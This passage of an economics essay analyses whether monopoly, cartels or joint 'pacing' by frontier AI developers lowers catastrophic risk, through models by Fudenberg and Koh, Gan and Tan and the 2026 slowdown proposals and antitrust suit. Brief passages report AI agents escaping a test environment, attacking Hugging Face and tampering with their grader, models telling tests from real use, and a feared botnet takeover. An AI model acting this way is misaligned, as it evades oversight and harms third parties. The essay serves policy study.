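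A single employer automates less because it bears all the lost sales, much as the lake's sole owner bears the lost catch. Buchanan's argument applies instead to the company that sells the AI, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model. If the AI costs 30 dollars a task to supply and the seller adds a markup of m dollars, seven employers automate 65 − m per cent of their tasks. The seller's most profitable markup is 32.50 dollars, which cuts automation to 32.5 per cent, close to the 35 per cent that maximises joint profit. A monopoly over AI would have almost the same effect as the tax, although the seller would keep the money. Employers would be about 4.50 dollars per task worse off than if nobody had AI, yet each would still find AI worth buying.

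The 35 per cent rate is best only if profits are all that count. If a dollar of wages counts for even half as much as a dollar of profit, the best rate with these numbers is zero. But output does not change in the basic model, so buyers get the same goods for less money, a gain that the sum of wages and profits leaves out. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and competing firms would automate too slowly.

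Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that layoffs have not been large or fast enough for their mechanism to show up in the data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calls the timing of the job losses that people already attribute to AI surprising, because models could do very little in 2022. It suggests that rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may also have contributed.

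### The capability of the best model

A monopolist that sells less still has a reason to improve its product. Suppose research costing 1.25v² dollars would raise what every buyer will pay for the factory's product by v dollars a unit. The monopolist chooses v = 20 and spends 500 dollars. It sells 50 units at 70 dollars each, and its profit rises from 1,600 dollars to 2,000. Competing firms that can copy one another immediately do no research, because none of them could charge extra for the result. They go on selling 80 units of the old product.

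The monopolist therefore sells fewer units of a more advanced product. Before counting harm, total welfare is 3,250 dollars under the monopoly and 3,200 under competition. If harm depends on how advanced the product is, not on how many units people use, the monopoly is worse when the improvement adds more than 50 dollars of harm.

Vipra and Korinek describe the risk that a few large AI developers earning monopoly profits would have more money to build powerful models than many developers with thin profits. Goldstein and Salib report that frontier companies currently put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. An AI developer's markup may therefore pay for the next model, while the factory's owners could spend theirs on anything.

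### The speed of improvement

A competing firm can do more research than a monopolist. Suppose one firm makes the improvement and the others need time to copy it. Until then, it can charge v dollars more than they do and still sell 80 units. If its lead lasts for the product's whole life, it earns 80v dollars before research costs and chooses v = 32, compared with the monopolist's 20. If the others catch up halfway through, it chooses 16. It does more research than the monopolist only if it keeps its lead for more than five-eighths of the product's life.

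Goldstein and Salib think that followers in AI will keep catching up quickly. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost 125 million in two years. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported training a model better than GPT-4 for just over 5 million dollars, compared with more than 100 million for GPT-4. Critics object that the lower figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the cheap training possible.

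Goldstein and Salib nevertheless argue that a little market power is useful. They credit the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt with showing that innovation is fastest at a "sweet spot", where firms face enough competition to make them innovate but not so much that they cannot profit. About four companies work at the frontier, and the rest catch up within months, so Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's concentration may be close to the best level. They recommend doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power in AI.

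If each advance adds to the danger, however, the market structure that produces the fastest innovation also produces the fastest growth in danger. A merger of all the leading developers might slow progress, because the merged firm would have no close rival. Fiercer competition might also slow it, by leaving developers unable to recover the cost of research. If competition were already that fierce, a cartel that raised prices would speed progress up. So whether market power raises or lowers the danger depends on how competitive the industry already is.

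Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to the case for slowing AI because it might destroy humanity, but they set it aside as "orthogonal to the question of market power". The two questions would be separate if market power affected only prices, but Goldstein and Salib argue that it also affects the pace of innovation. Market power therefore matters to anyone who thinks the pace is the danger. Their evidence of rapid progress, falling prices and changing leaders does not show whether a different number of firms would have innovated more slowly. Economists disagree about how the number of firms affects innovation in industries generally, as the research on patent races shows.

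### The number of developers

Each additional developer raises the chance that someone carelessly releases a dangerous model. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent with five developers and 9.6 per cent with ten. Vipra and Korinek point out that competitive pressure can also lead developers to skimp on safety research, which may raise each developer's own chance of a careless release. They add that a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

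A merger reduces the number of developers, but a cartel does not, because its members keep their separate models and its higher prices attract newcomers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek expected high training costs to push the frontier towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib reply that those costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI might spend 1 billion dollars to train a model and 5 billion to run it, and receive more than 13 billion in revenue. If they are right, the number of developers will not fall on its own.

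### Rare disasters

For a rare disaster, the external harm per unit is the chance that one more unit causes the disaster, multiplied by the loss. To use the factory's numbers, suppose each unit is a large block of AI use and prices are in billions of dollars. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 trillion dollars, a little less than a year of world output. A block that adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster then does 20 billion dollars of expected harm, the level at which monopoly and competition are equally good.

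The table shows total welfare in billions of dollars. The probabilities are assumptions, and chances this small can simply be added together.

| Chance of disaster per block | Expected harm per block | Chance of disaster under competition (80 blocks) | Welfare under competition | Welfare under monopoly | Welfare at best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.08% | 3,120 | 2,360 | 3,120.5 |
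| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.8% | 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,450 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 40 | 3.2% | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8% | −4,800 | −1,600 | 0 |

In the last row, the expected harm of a block exceeds 80 billion dollars, so the best output is zero. No market structure leads to zero output, so someone would have to forbid the activity.

Monopoly is better than both competition and a ban only if the chance of disaster under competition is between about 1.6 and 4.8 per cent. With a loss ten times as large, the range is 0.16 to 0.48 per cent. If the disaster killed everyone, and each of eight billion lives counted for 10 million dollars, the range would be 2 to 6 in 100,000. Whatever the size of the loss, the upper end is only three times the lower end, and people's estimates of the risk can easily differ by more than that. Evidence may be slow to narrow these differences. Bengio and colleagues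 report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Even if the risk is probably low, the chance that it is high can make monopoly better than competition on average. Suppose someone puts a 75 per cent probability on a risk of 1 in 100,000 per block and a 25 per cent probability on a risk of 1 in 1,000. Compared with competition, monopoly costs society 760 billion dollars in the first case and saves it 3,200 billion in the second, for an average gain of 230 billion. If the risk is in fact high, a ban would be better still.

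All of this assumes that each block of use adds to the risk. If the disaster depends instead on whether anyone builds a sufficiently capable model, cutting use from 80 blocks to 40 avoids no harm and costs 800 billion dollars, no matter how likely the disaster is.

### Benefits that a slowdown forgoes

AI can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. Goldstein and Salib mention scientific discoveries, cures for diseases and faster economic growth. If each of the factory's units did outsiders 30 dollars of harm and 15 dollars of good, the net harm would be 15 dollars per unit, and monopoly would lower total welfare by 200 dollars instead of raising it by 400.

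Goldstein and Salib sketch one possible future in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year, from 110 trillion dollars to 672 trillion in 2045. If a slowdown held growth to 3 per cent in one of those years, output in 2045 would be about 43 trillion dollars, or roughly 6 per cent, lower. If output stayed 6 per cent lower for good, the loss would equal the expected loss from a 6 per cent chance of permanently losing all output. Measured in dollars, the slowdown would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of losing all output by more than 6 percentage points.

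Measuring in dollars overstates the loss from waiting, though, because a rich world would suffer much less from losing 6 per cent of its output than from losing everything. The gap would also close if fast growth lasted a year longer.

A high price for existing models is a poor way to gain time to deal with AI's dangers. Bengio and colleagues note that people already use AI in healthcare, research and education. Wider use of models whose behaviour people know may bring many of these benefits with little new danger, but a monopoly price reduces that use.

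### The costs of concentrated control

A monopoly over AI could also do harm that a monopoly over the factory's product would not. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) discusses how concentration in the market for increasingly powerful AI could become an "unprecedented accumulation of power". Economic Policy's summary of the study, *AI monopolies*, warns that one or two providers might control a significant part of the economy and shape regulation to suit themselves. Such a provider would be better placed than the factory's owner to block the reforms that would make its monopoly unnecessary. Vipra and Korinek point out that large companies can more easily afford to comply with regulation, so a developer's call for stricter rules may reflect concern about safety, a wish to keep rivals out, or both.

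Dependence on one model also means that a single flaw can affect every user. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and that damage grows with the square of the share of users who depend on a flawed model. Ten models with equal shares and independent flaws then cause about a ninth of the expected damage of one model serving everyone. The advantage shrinks if developers train on similar data and their models share flaws as a result.

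Nobody has a good estimate of these costs, but the factory example shows how large they would have to be to matter. If leaving control with one firm costs society C dollars, monopoly beats competition only if the harm per unit is above 20 + C/40 dollars, and beats having no market only if the harm is below 60 − C/40 dollars. Once C reaches 800 dollars, half of the monopolist's profit, no level of harm satisfies both conditions.

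## Models of AI developers that share the risk of disaster

In the rare-disaster example, the seller lost nothing if the disaster happened. Four papers written since late 2025 assume instead that a disaster would end the developers' own profits. That gives developers a selfish reason to slow down, like the bank that lends safely to keep its licence, but rivals may still race if each expects the other to carry on. Rivals in a cartel could agree to slow down together, but they would do so only as far as the cartel's profits justified. The relevant comparison is therefore between the speed rivals choose separately, the speed they would choose as one firm, and the speed that is best for society.

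### When two firms would rather slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two AI developers. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (no increase) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard rate λ, the chance per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

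Firm i's profit is proportional to exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Profit rises with the firm's own capability at the proportional rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

Suppose a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year, α is 0.15, β is 0.05 and g is 0.5. The firms discount future profit at r = 20 per cent a year. If both race, each firm's profit grows by α − β, or 10 per cent a year. If both advance at the threshold's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profit grows by 5 per cent a year, but there is no risk.

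For two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 6.67 times current annual profit. A constant hazard acts like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, here 5 per cent a year. The discount rate drops out. Two firms acting as a cartel would therefore slow to the safe pace only if racing carried a hazard of at least 5 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 33 per cent, but they would still race because they count only the profits they themselves would lose in a disaster.

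The hazard probably grows as models get further ahead of safety work. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to the firms. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.93 percentage points for each year of racing, the effective hazard is 5 per cent, although the actual hazard does not pass 5 per cent until the sixth year. A cartel is more willing to slow down when safety progress is faster, because slowing down then means giving up less growth. At g = 0.8, it would pace once the effective hazard reached 2 per cent.

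### What the two firms do without an agreement

The table gives the value of each course of action to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit. It also lists the outcomes that can last because neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone.

| Hazard while racing | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
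| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Pacing |

Below 5 per cent, no threat can keep the firms at the safe pace, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get from pacing.

The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, or 7.5 per cent. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, with its capability at the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. Slowing to the safe pace reduces the firm's profit growth by 7.5 points a year, because the rival does not slow down in return. The firm will still slow down if the hazard is above 7.5 per cent, since it avoids the risk until the rival catches up. Above that level, racing regardless is no longer the best reply to such a rival.

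Between the boundaries, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. An agreement could help by leading each firm to expect the other to pace. But forming a cartel does not lower the 5 per cent threshold, because a cartel begins to prefer pacing at the same hazard at which rivals can pace without one.

Three complications make a cartel less reliable than the formula suggests:

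- The firms may already be past the threshold. Their existing models then remain dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing. At a hazard of 6 per cent, the firms would pause for at most about seven months to let safety catch up. If it needed longer, they would race on. At 10 per cent they would wait up to 2.3 years.
- A merged firm might close one of the laboratories. If its profit then rose with capability at the full rate α, with no rival's progress to offset it, pacing would cost it 7.5 points of growth a year. It would slow down only above 7.5 per cent, so two cooperating firms would be more cautious than one.
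- Pacing may not be the most profitable plan. Fudenberg and Koh show that when α exceeds r + λ, the firms can both earn more by taking turns to develop at full speed, which exposes everyone to the hazard.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use new AI models internally before they release them. In one version of their economic model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its new AI model, and that profits and risk depend on deployed AI models. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival starts to race in response.

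In the example, pacing cannot survive even a short lag if the hazard is below 5 per cent. The longest lag it can survive is about three months at a hazard of 5.1 per cent and 3.3 years at 6 per cent. At 7.5 per cent or more, it can survive any lag.

These limits are sensitive to how much customers care which firm leads. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, joint racing still raises profit by 10 per cent a year, but a lead is worth much more. At a hazard of 6 per cent, the longest tolerable lag then falls from 3.3 years to about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the actual lag. Quick detection also makes cheating unattractive in a sales cartel, but there the market price gives members some evidence about one another's sales, whereas a secret research programme may not affect any price.

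### How quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can never resume and that danger comes only from building more capable models, not from using existing ones. It finds that two firms that see each other's decisions immediately will not race forever if the hazard eventually outweighs the private gain from going further. Both stop somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and a higher ceiling.

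With the exponential profits used above, competing firms and a monopolist both stop when the hazard reaches α, or 15 per cent a year. Firms that could commit to a common stopping point would stop at α − β, or 10 per cent, because each would take into account the profit that its progress takes from the other.

Suppose the annual hazard starts at 1 per cent and grows continuously at 20 per cent a year. The cartel stops after 11.5 years and the competitors after 13.5. The chance of disaster before they stop is about 36 per cent under the cartel and 50 per cent under competition, so the cartel is safer but still accepts a large risk.

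Firms may never stop racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The first firm to stop loses customers until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose the hazard is constant at 16 per cent, so that each firm would like to stop now if the other did too. If a firm takes more than two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to race until disaster comes. At a hazard of 25 per cent the limit is five years, because racing forever is worth less.

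Faster news does not always help, because a firm may also doubt that its rival is rational. Suppose the hazard is 20 per cent and each firm thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other will keep going whatever happens. The paper's formulas give these outcomes for firms that are in fact rational.

| Average time to learn that the rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
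| 2 years | Neither ever stops |
| 1 year | The chance that neither ever stops is at most 21% |

When news that a rival has stopped takes 2.5 years to arrive, two firms that expect each other to stop on an agreed date will do so, because waiting for proof would take too long. With a two-year delay, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to check first, so the plan fails. With a one-year delay, a firm can stop before its rival, because a rational rival will soon follow. If the firms trusted each other much less, they would not stop however quickly the news arrived.

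### The prize for leading and the shared hazard

Rival developers race partly because being ahead brings rewards and partly because each ignores the risk it imposes on the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes with a model in which three equal laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows each month, so in a slower takeoff the laboratories know more about safety when AI reaches each dangerous level.

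A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the gains of all three. If none happens, each laboratory receives a fixed value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year ahead of two tied rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 per cent. Gan took the baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

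The three laboratories lose 0.25 per cent of their payoff in interest for each month they delay. If they act as one, they wait another month whenever doing so lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) by more than 0.25 per cent. A laboratory deciding alone also expects to lose about 2.5 per cent of its payoff for each month it falls behind, because it becomes less likely to win the prize. Its own delay lowers the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by more than 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 per cent.

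| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but leading earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Laboratories act as one | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the laboratories act as one, the chance of catastrophe falls by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 per cent of that reduction. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Gan reports the average of the prize's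 two shares, 65 per cent.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not estimates of how real laboratories behave. Gan set the prize for leading so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the prize had to explain whatever interest and shared hazard did not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize accounts for 69 or 20 per cent of the gap, depending on the order in which the factors are counted, and 44 per cent on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, interest and shared hazard alone would lead the laboratories to spend more than half their computing power on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though their question was not limited to a full-speed takeoff.

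The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories. With two instead of three, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance is 53 per cent, compared with 81 per cent with four. Gan assumes that splitting the industry among more laboratories does not by itself add danger if they all move at the same speed, so the difference comes only from how hard they race.

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two also slow a little, from 50 per cent research to 35 per cent, so there is no leakage in the sense of outsiders speeding up. But the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent, because the two laboratories that still race can cause the disaster by themselves. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

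Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement if each published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, so speeding up would bring the danger and the arrival date forward for all of them equally. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The coordinated laboratories in Gan's model nearly halt their research, while Fudenberg and Koh's cartel may race. The difference comes mainly from how much they lose by delaying. Gan's laboratories receive their whole payoff at the end of the takeoff, and the model leaves out earlier sales, so delay reduces the payoff's value by about 3 per cent a year. They also gain more safety knowledge for each month they wait. In both papers, a profit-maximising cartel slows down when avoiding the hazard is worth more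 to it than the profit it postpones, but the papers make very different assumptions about both amounts.

### Deploying first because the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster may not deter rivals at all. In the model, two rivals can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Suppose deployment costs $90 billion and the AI has a 0.9 probability of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy gets its whole value, V. If not, each rival loses $1,000 billion, no matter who deployed it.

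In billions of dollars, the leader's expected payoff is 0.9V − 100 − 90 and the follower's is −100. Both include the expected disaster loss of 100, so that loss doesn't affect a rival's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is above 100 billion, and this threshold would be the same if the disaster were ten times as costly.

At a value of 150 billion dollars, the leader expects to lose 55 billion by deploying, but it deploys because following would cost it 100 billion. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 100 to 211 billion dollars and widens as the disaster gets worse.

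Two rivals acting as one would count both losses and deploy only if V were above $322 billion. Tan calls this the social planner's threshold, but it is a cartel's threshold, because the planner counts only the two players. If the rest of the world would lose another $98 trillion, society should wait until V reached about $11.2 trillion, some 35 times the cartel's threshold.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, waiting would be worth zero, which is better than losing 55 billion. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. He contrasts his paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and can cooperate if the loss from disaster would exceed the gain from moving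 first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other throughout, which is why danger does deter them. Whether danger would deter real developers therefore depends on whether one firm's restraint would change what its rivals do.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the follower received 34.5 per cent of the value, each rival would wait until V reached 322 billion, as a cartel would. Sharing profits, as cartel members do, therefore removes much of the reason to hurry. Alternatively, a regulator could require a developer to post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys an unsafe system. Tan calculates that the bond would have to equal the two players' combined loss, and accepts that nobody could post that much if the loss were global ruin.

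He also warns that monitoring can backfire near the end of a race. A developer can safely wait if it knows its rival is years behind, but a lagging developer that sees its rival about to finish may rush out its own unsafe system.

### Buyers and bystanders

These models all leave out buyers, who lose when better products arrive late, and bystanders, who would be harmed by a disaster but get none of the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore any of society's losses.

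We can add buyers and bystanders to the example with a 5 per cent threshold. Suppose the industry earns 100 billion dollars a year, buyers gain another 400 billion, and a disaster would end both and cost bystanders 100 trillion dollars. The table uses the firms' discount rate of 20 per cent for everyone.

| What counts | Growth in benefits when firms race | Hazard above which pacing is better |
|---|---|---|
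| Profit only (the cartel's choice) | 10% a year | 5% |
| Profit and buyers | 10% a year | 5% |
| Profit and buyers | 20% a year | 10% |
| Profit, buyers and bystanders | 10% a year | 0.3% |
| Profit, buyers and bystanders | 20% a year | 2.9% |

Counting buyers' benefits does not change whether racing or pacing is better if those benefits grow at the same rate as profits, because a disaster would end them too. But rivalry may pass much of the gain from better models to buyers, so their benefits grow faster than profits. In the third row, the combined benefits grow by 20 per cent a year under racing and 10 per cent under pacing. A cartel facing a hazard between 5 and 10 per cent would then slow down too readily because it ignores buyers' benefits, just as the factory's owner ignores what buyers would have paid for the unsold units.

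Adding bystanders has the opposite effect, which is larger with these numbers. The cartel ignores their loss, which is 200 times the industry's and buyers' combined annual benefits. Lowering the discount rate from 20 to 12 per cent a year raises the threshold from 0.3 per cent to a little over 1 per cent, because decades of faster growth then count for more.

When the hazard is between 2.9 and 5 per cent, the cartel races even though society would be better off if it slowed down, whichever growth rate is right for buyers. Above 5 per cent, the cartel slows down, which is better for society if bystanders would lose 100 trillion dollars.

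## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI, judged as output restrictions

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI developers publicly proposed a joint slowdown in improving their models. They did not propose to raise prices or sell less, but a group of their customers soon sued them for agreeing to restrict output.

### What Amodei proposed

The plan came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and he feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the systems. He also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds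 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

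The second step is the one that resembles a cartel. According to Holland & Knight, developers might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the way they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before anyone developed it further.

Amodei knew that antitrust law was an obstacle to talks between developers. He wanted the government to mediate the talks or "at least enable" them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to attend.

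Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Dario Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. The customers who sued say that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also confirmed his agreement that day. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

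### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

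These promises do not limit how much computing power a company may use, how capable its models may become or how soon it may start on the next one. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

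The accord therefore does not restrict output. It is an agreement to take care, as if every factory owner promised to fit a filter of their choice. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could in principle lead to a limit on speed.

### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this will make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

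*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they date the coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety but want each company to answer for its own conduct. To win, they would have to show that the executives made an agreement, not just that they voiced similar opinions.

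The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts do not accept the welfare argument for restricting output as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because courts judge a restraint by its effect on competition, not by whether competition is good for the public. A judge following that rule would not weigh the harm a slowdown spares bystanders against the loss to subscribers.

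Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps rivals out. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

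Critics on the left and the right suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it also suggests how to structure safety talks. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the plan would burden new companies and protect established ones.

Altman wrote that OpenAI could begin giving the public confidence in its safety without waiting for an exemption. That is plausible for admitting evaluators, which a company can do without consulting its rivals. Holland & Knight see more risk in the second step. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection, so they think Congress may need to create a further safe harbour. They add that a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting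 its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

### The quantity that a slowdown restricts

Amodei fears losing control of highly capable models, which can happen before anyone sells them. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model. A cartel that raised the price of existing models would not have prevented the attack, and neither would Musk's idea of holding back new capabilities from the public while research continues. It would instead reduce misuse by customers.

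A limit on the speed of development targets the danger more directly, but much depends on its wording. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, one possibility is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor.

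A fixed wait slows development more as AI gets faster at building AI. If a new generation takes 120 days to build with the help of the previous one, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 75 per cent longer. If the work takes 30 days, the wait makes the cycle four times as long. However fast the work becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

But the wait limits the number of generations, not the size of each improvement. A developer could make fewer, larger improvements, which may be harder to test. It could also keep working with its older models in the meantime. Amodei's plan would partly cover this gap by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

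Existing AI products would stay on sale throughout a pacing agreement. Customers would lose because better models would arrive later, unlike the factory's buyers, who lose because 40 units go unsold.

### The size of the harm

Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and more as AI grew more powerful. He told CBS News that the chance of something bad is "very low" if developers build AI the right way and "very high" if they build it the wrong way. These estimates are too vague to use in a calculation.

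We can also start with the cost of a slowdown and calculate the reduction in risk that would justify it. Suppose that a six-month delay postpones an improvement worth 10 dollars a month to each of 100 million subscribers. They lose 6 billion dollars in total. If the botnet would do 300 billion dollars of damage, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than 2 percentage points. Businesses may lose far more than subscribers do. If the delay costs 60 billion dollars in total, it must lower the chance by more than 20 points, which is a lot to expect from six months. For a disaster costing 100 trillion dollars, a reduction of just over 0.06 points would justify the same 60 billion.

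People who fear only costly cyberattacks and people who fear a global catastrophe can reasonably disagree about the same proposal. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and on that view almost any delay does more harm than good.

A delay helps much less if nobody uses the time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of the 300-billion-dollar botnet and the delay does nothing but postpone it by six months. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the postponement is worth about 0.7 billion dollars, far below even the subscribers' loss of 6 billion.

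Amodei similarly thinks that earlier calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend the time making models' goals match human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing.

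The agreement would thus aim to make companies take more care, which a monopolist's output restriction does nothing to encourage. But a limit on speed does not oblige a company to spend the extra time on safety. It could move its safety researchers to new products while everyone waits. Anthropic says it has delayed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is how the argument requires the time to be used. A pact would need to require the same of every member, and someone would have to verify that they complied.

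### Developers who stay outside

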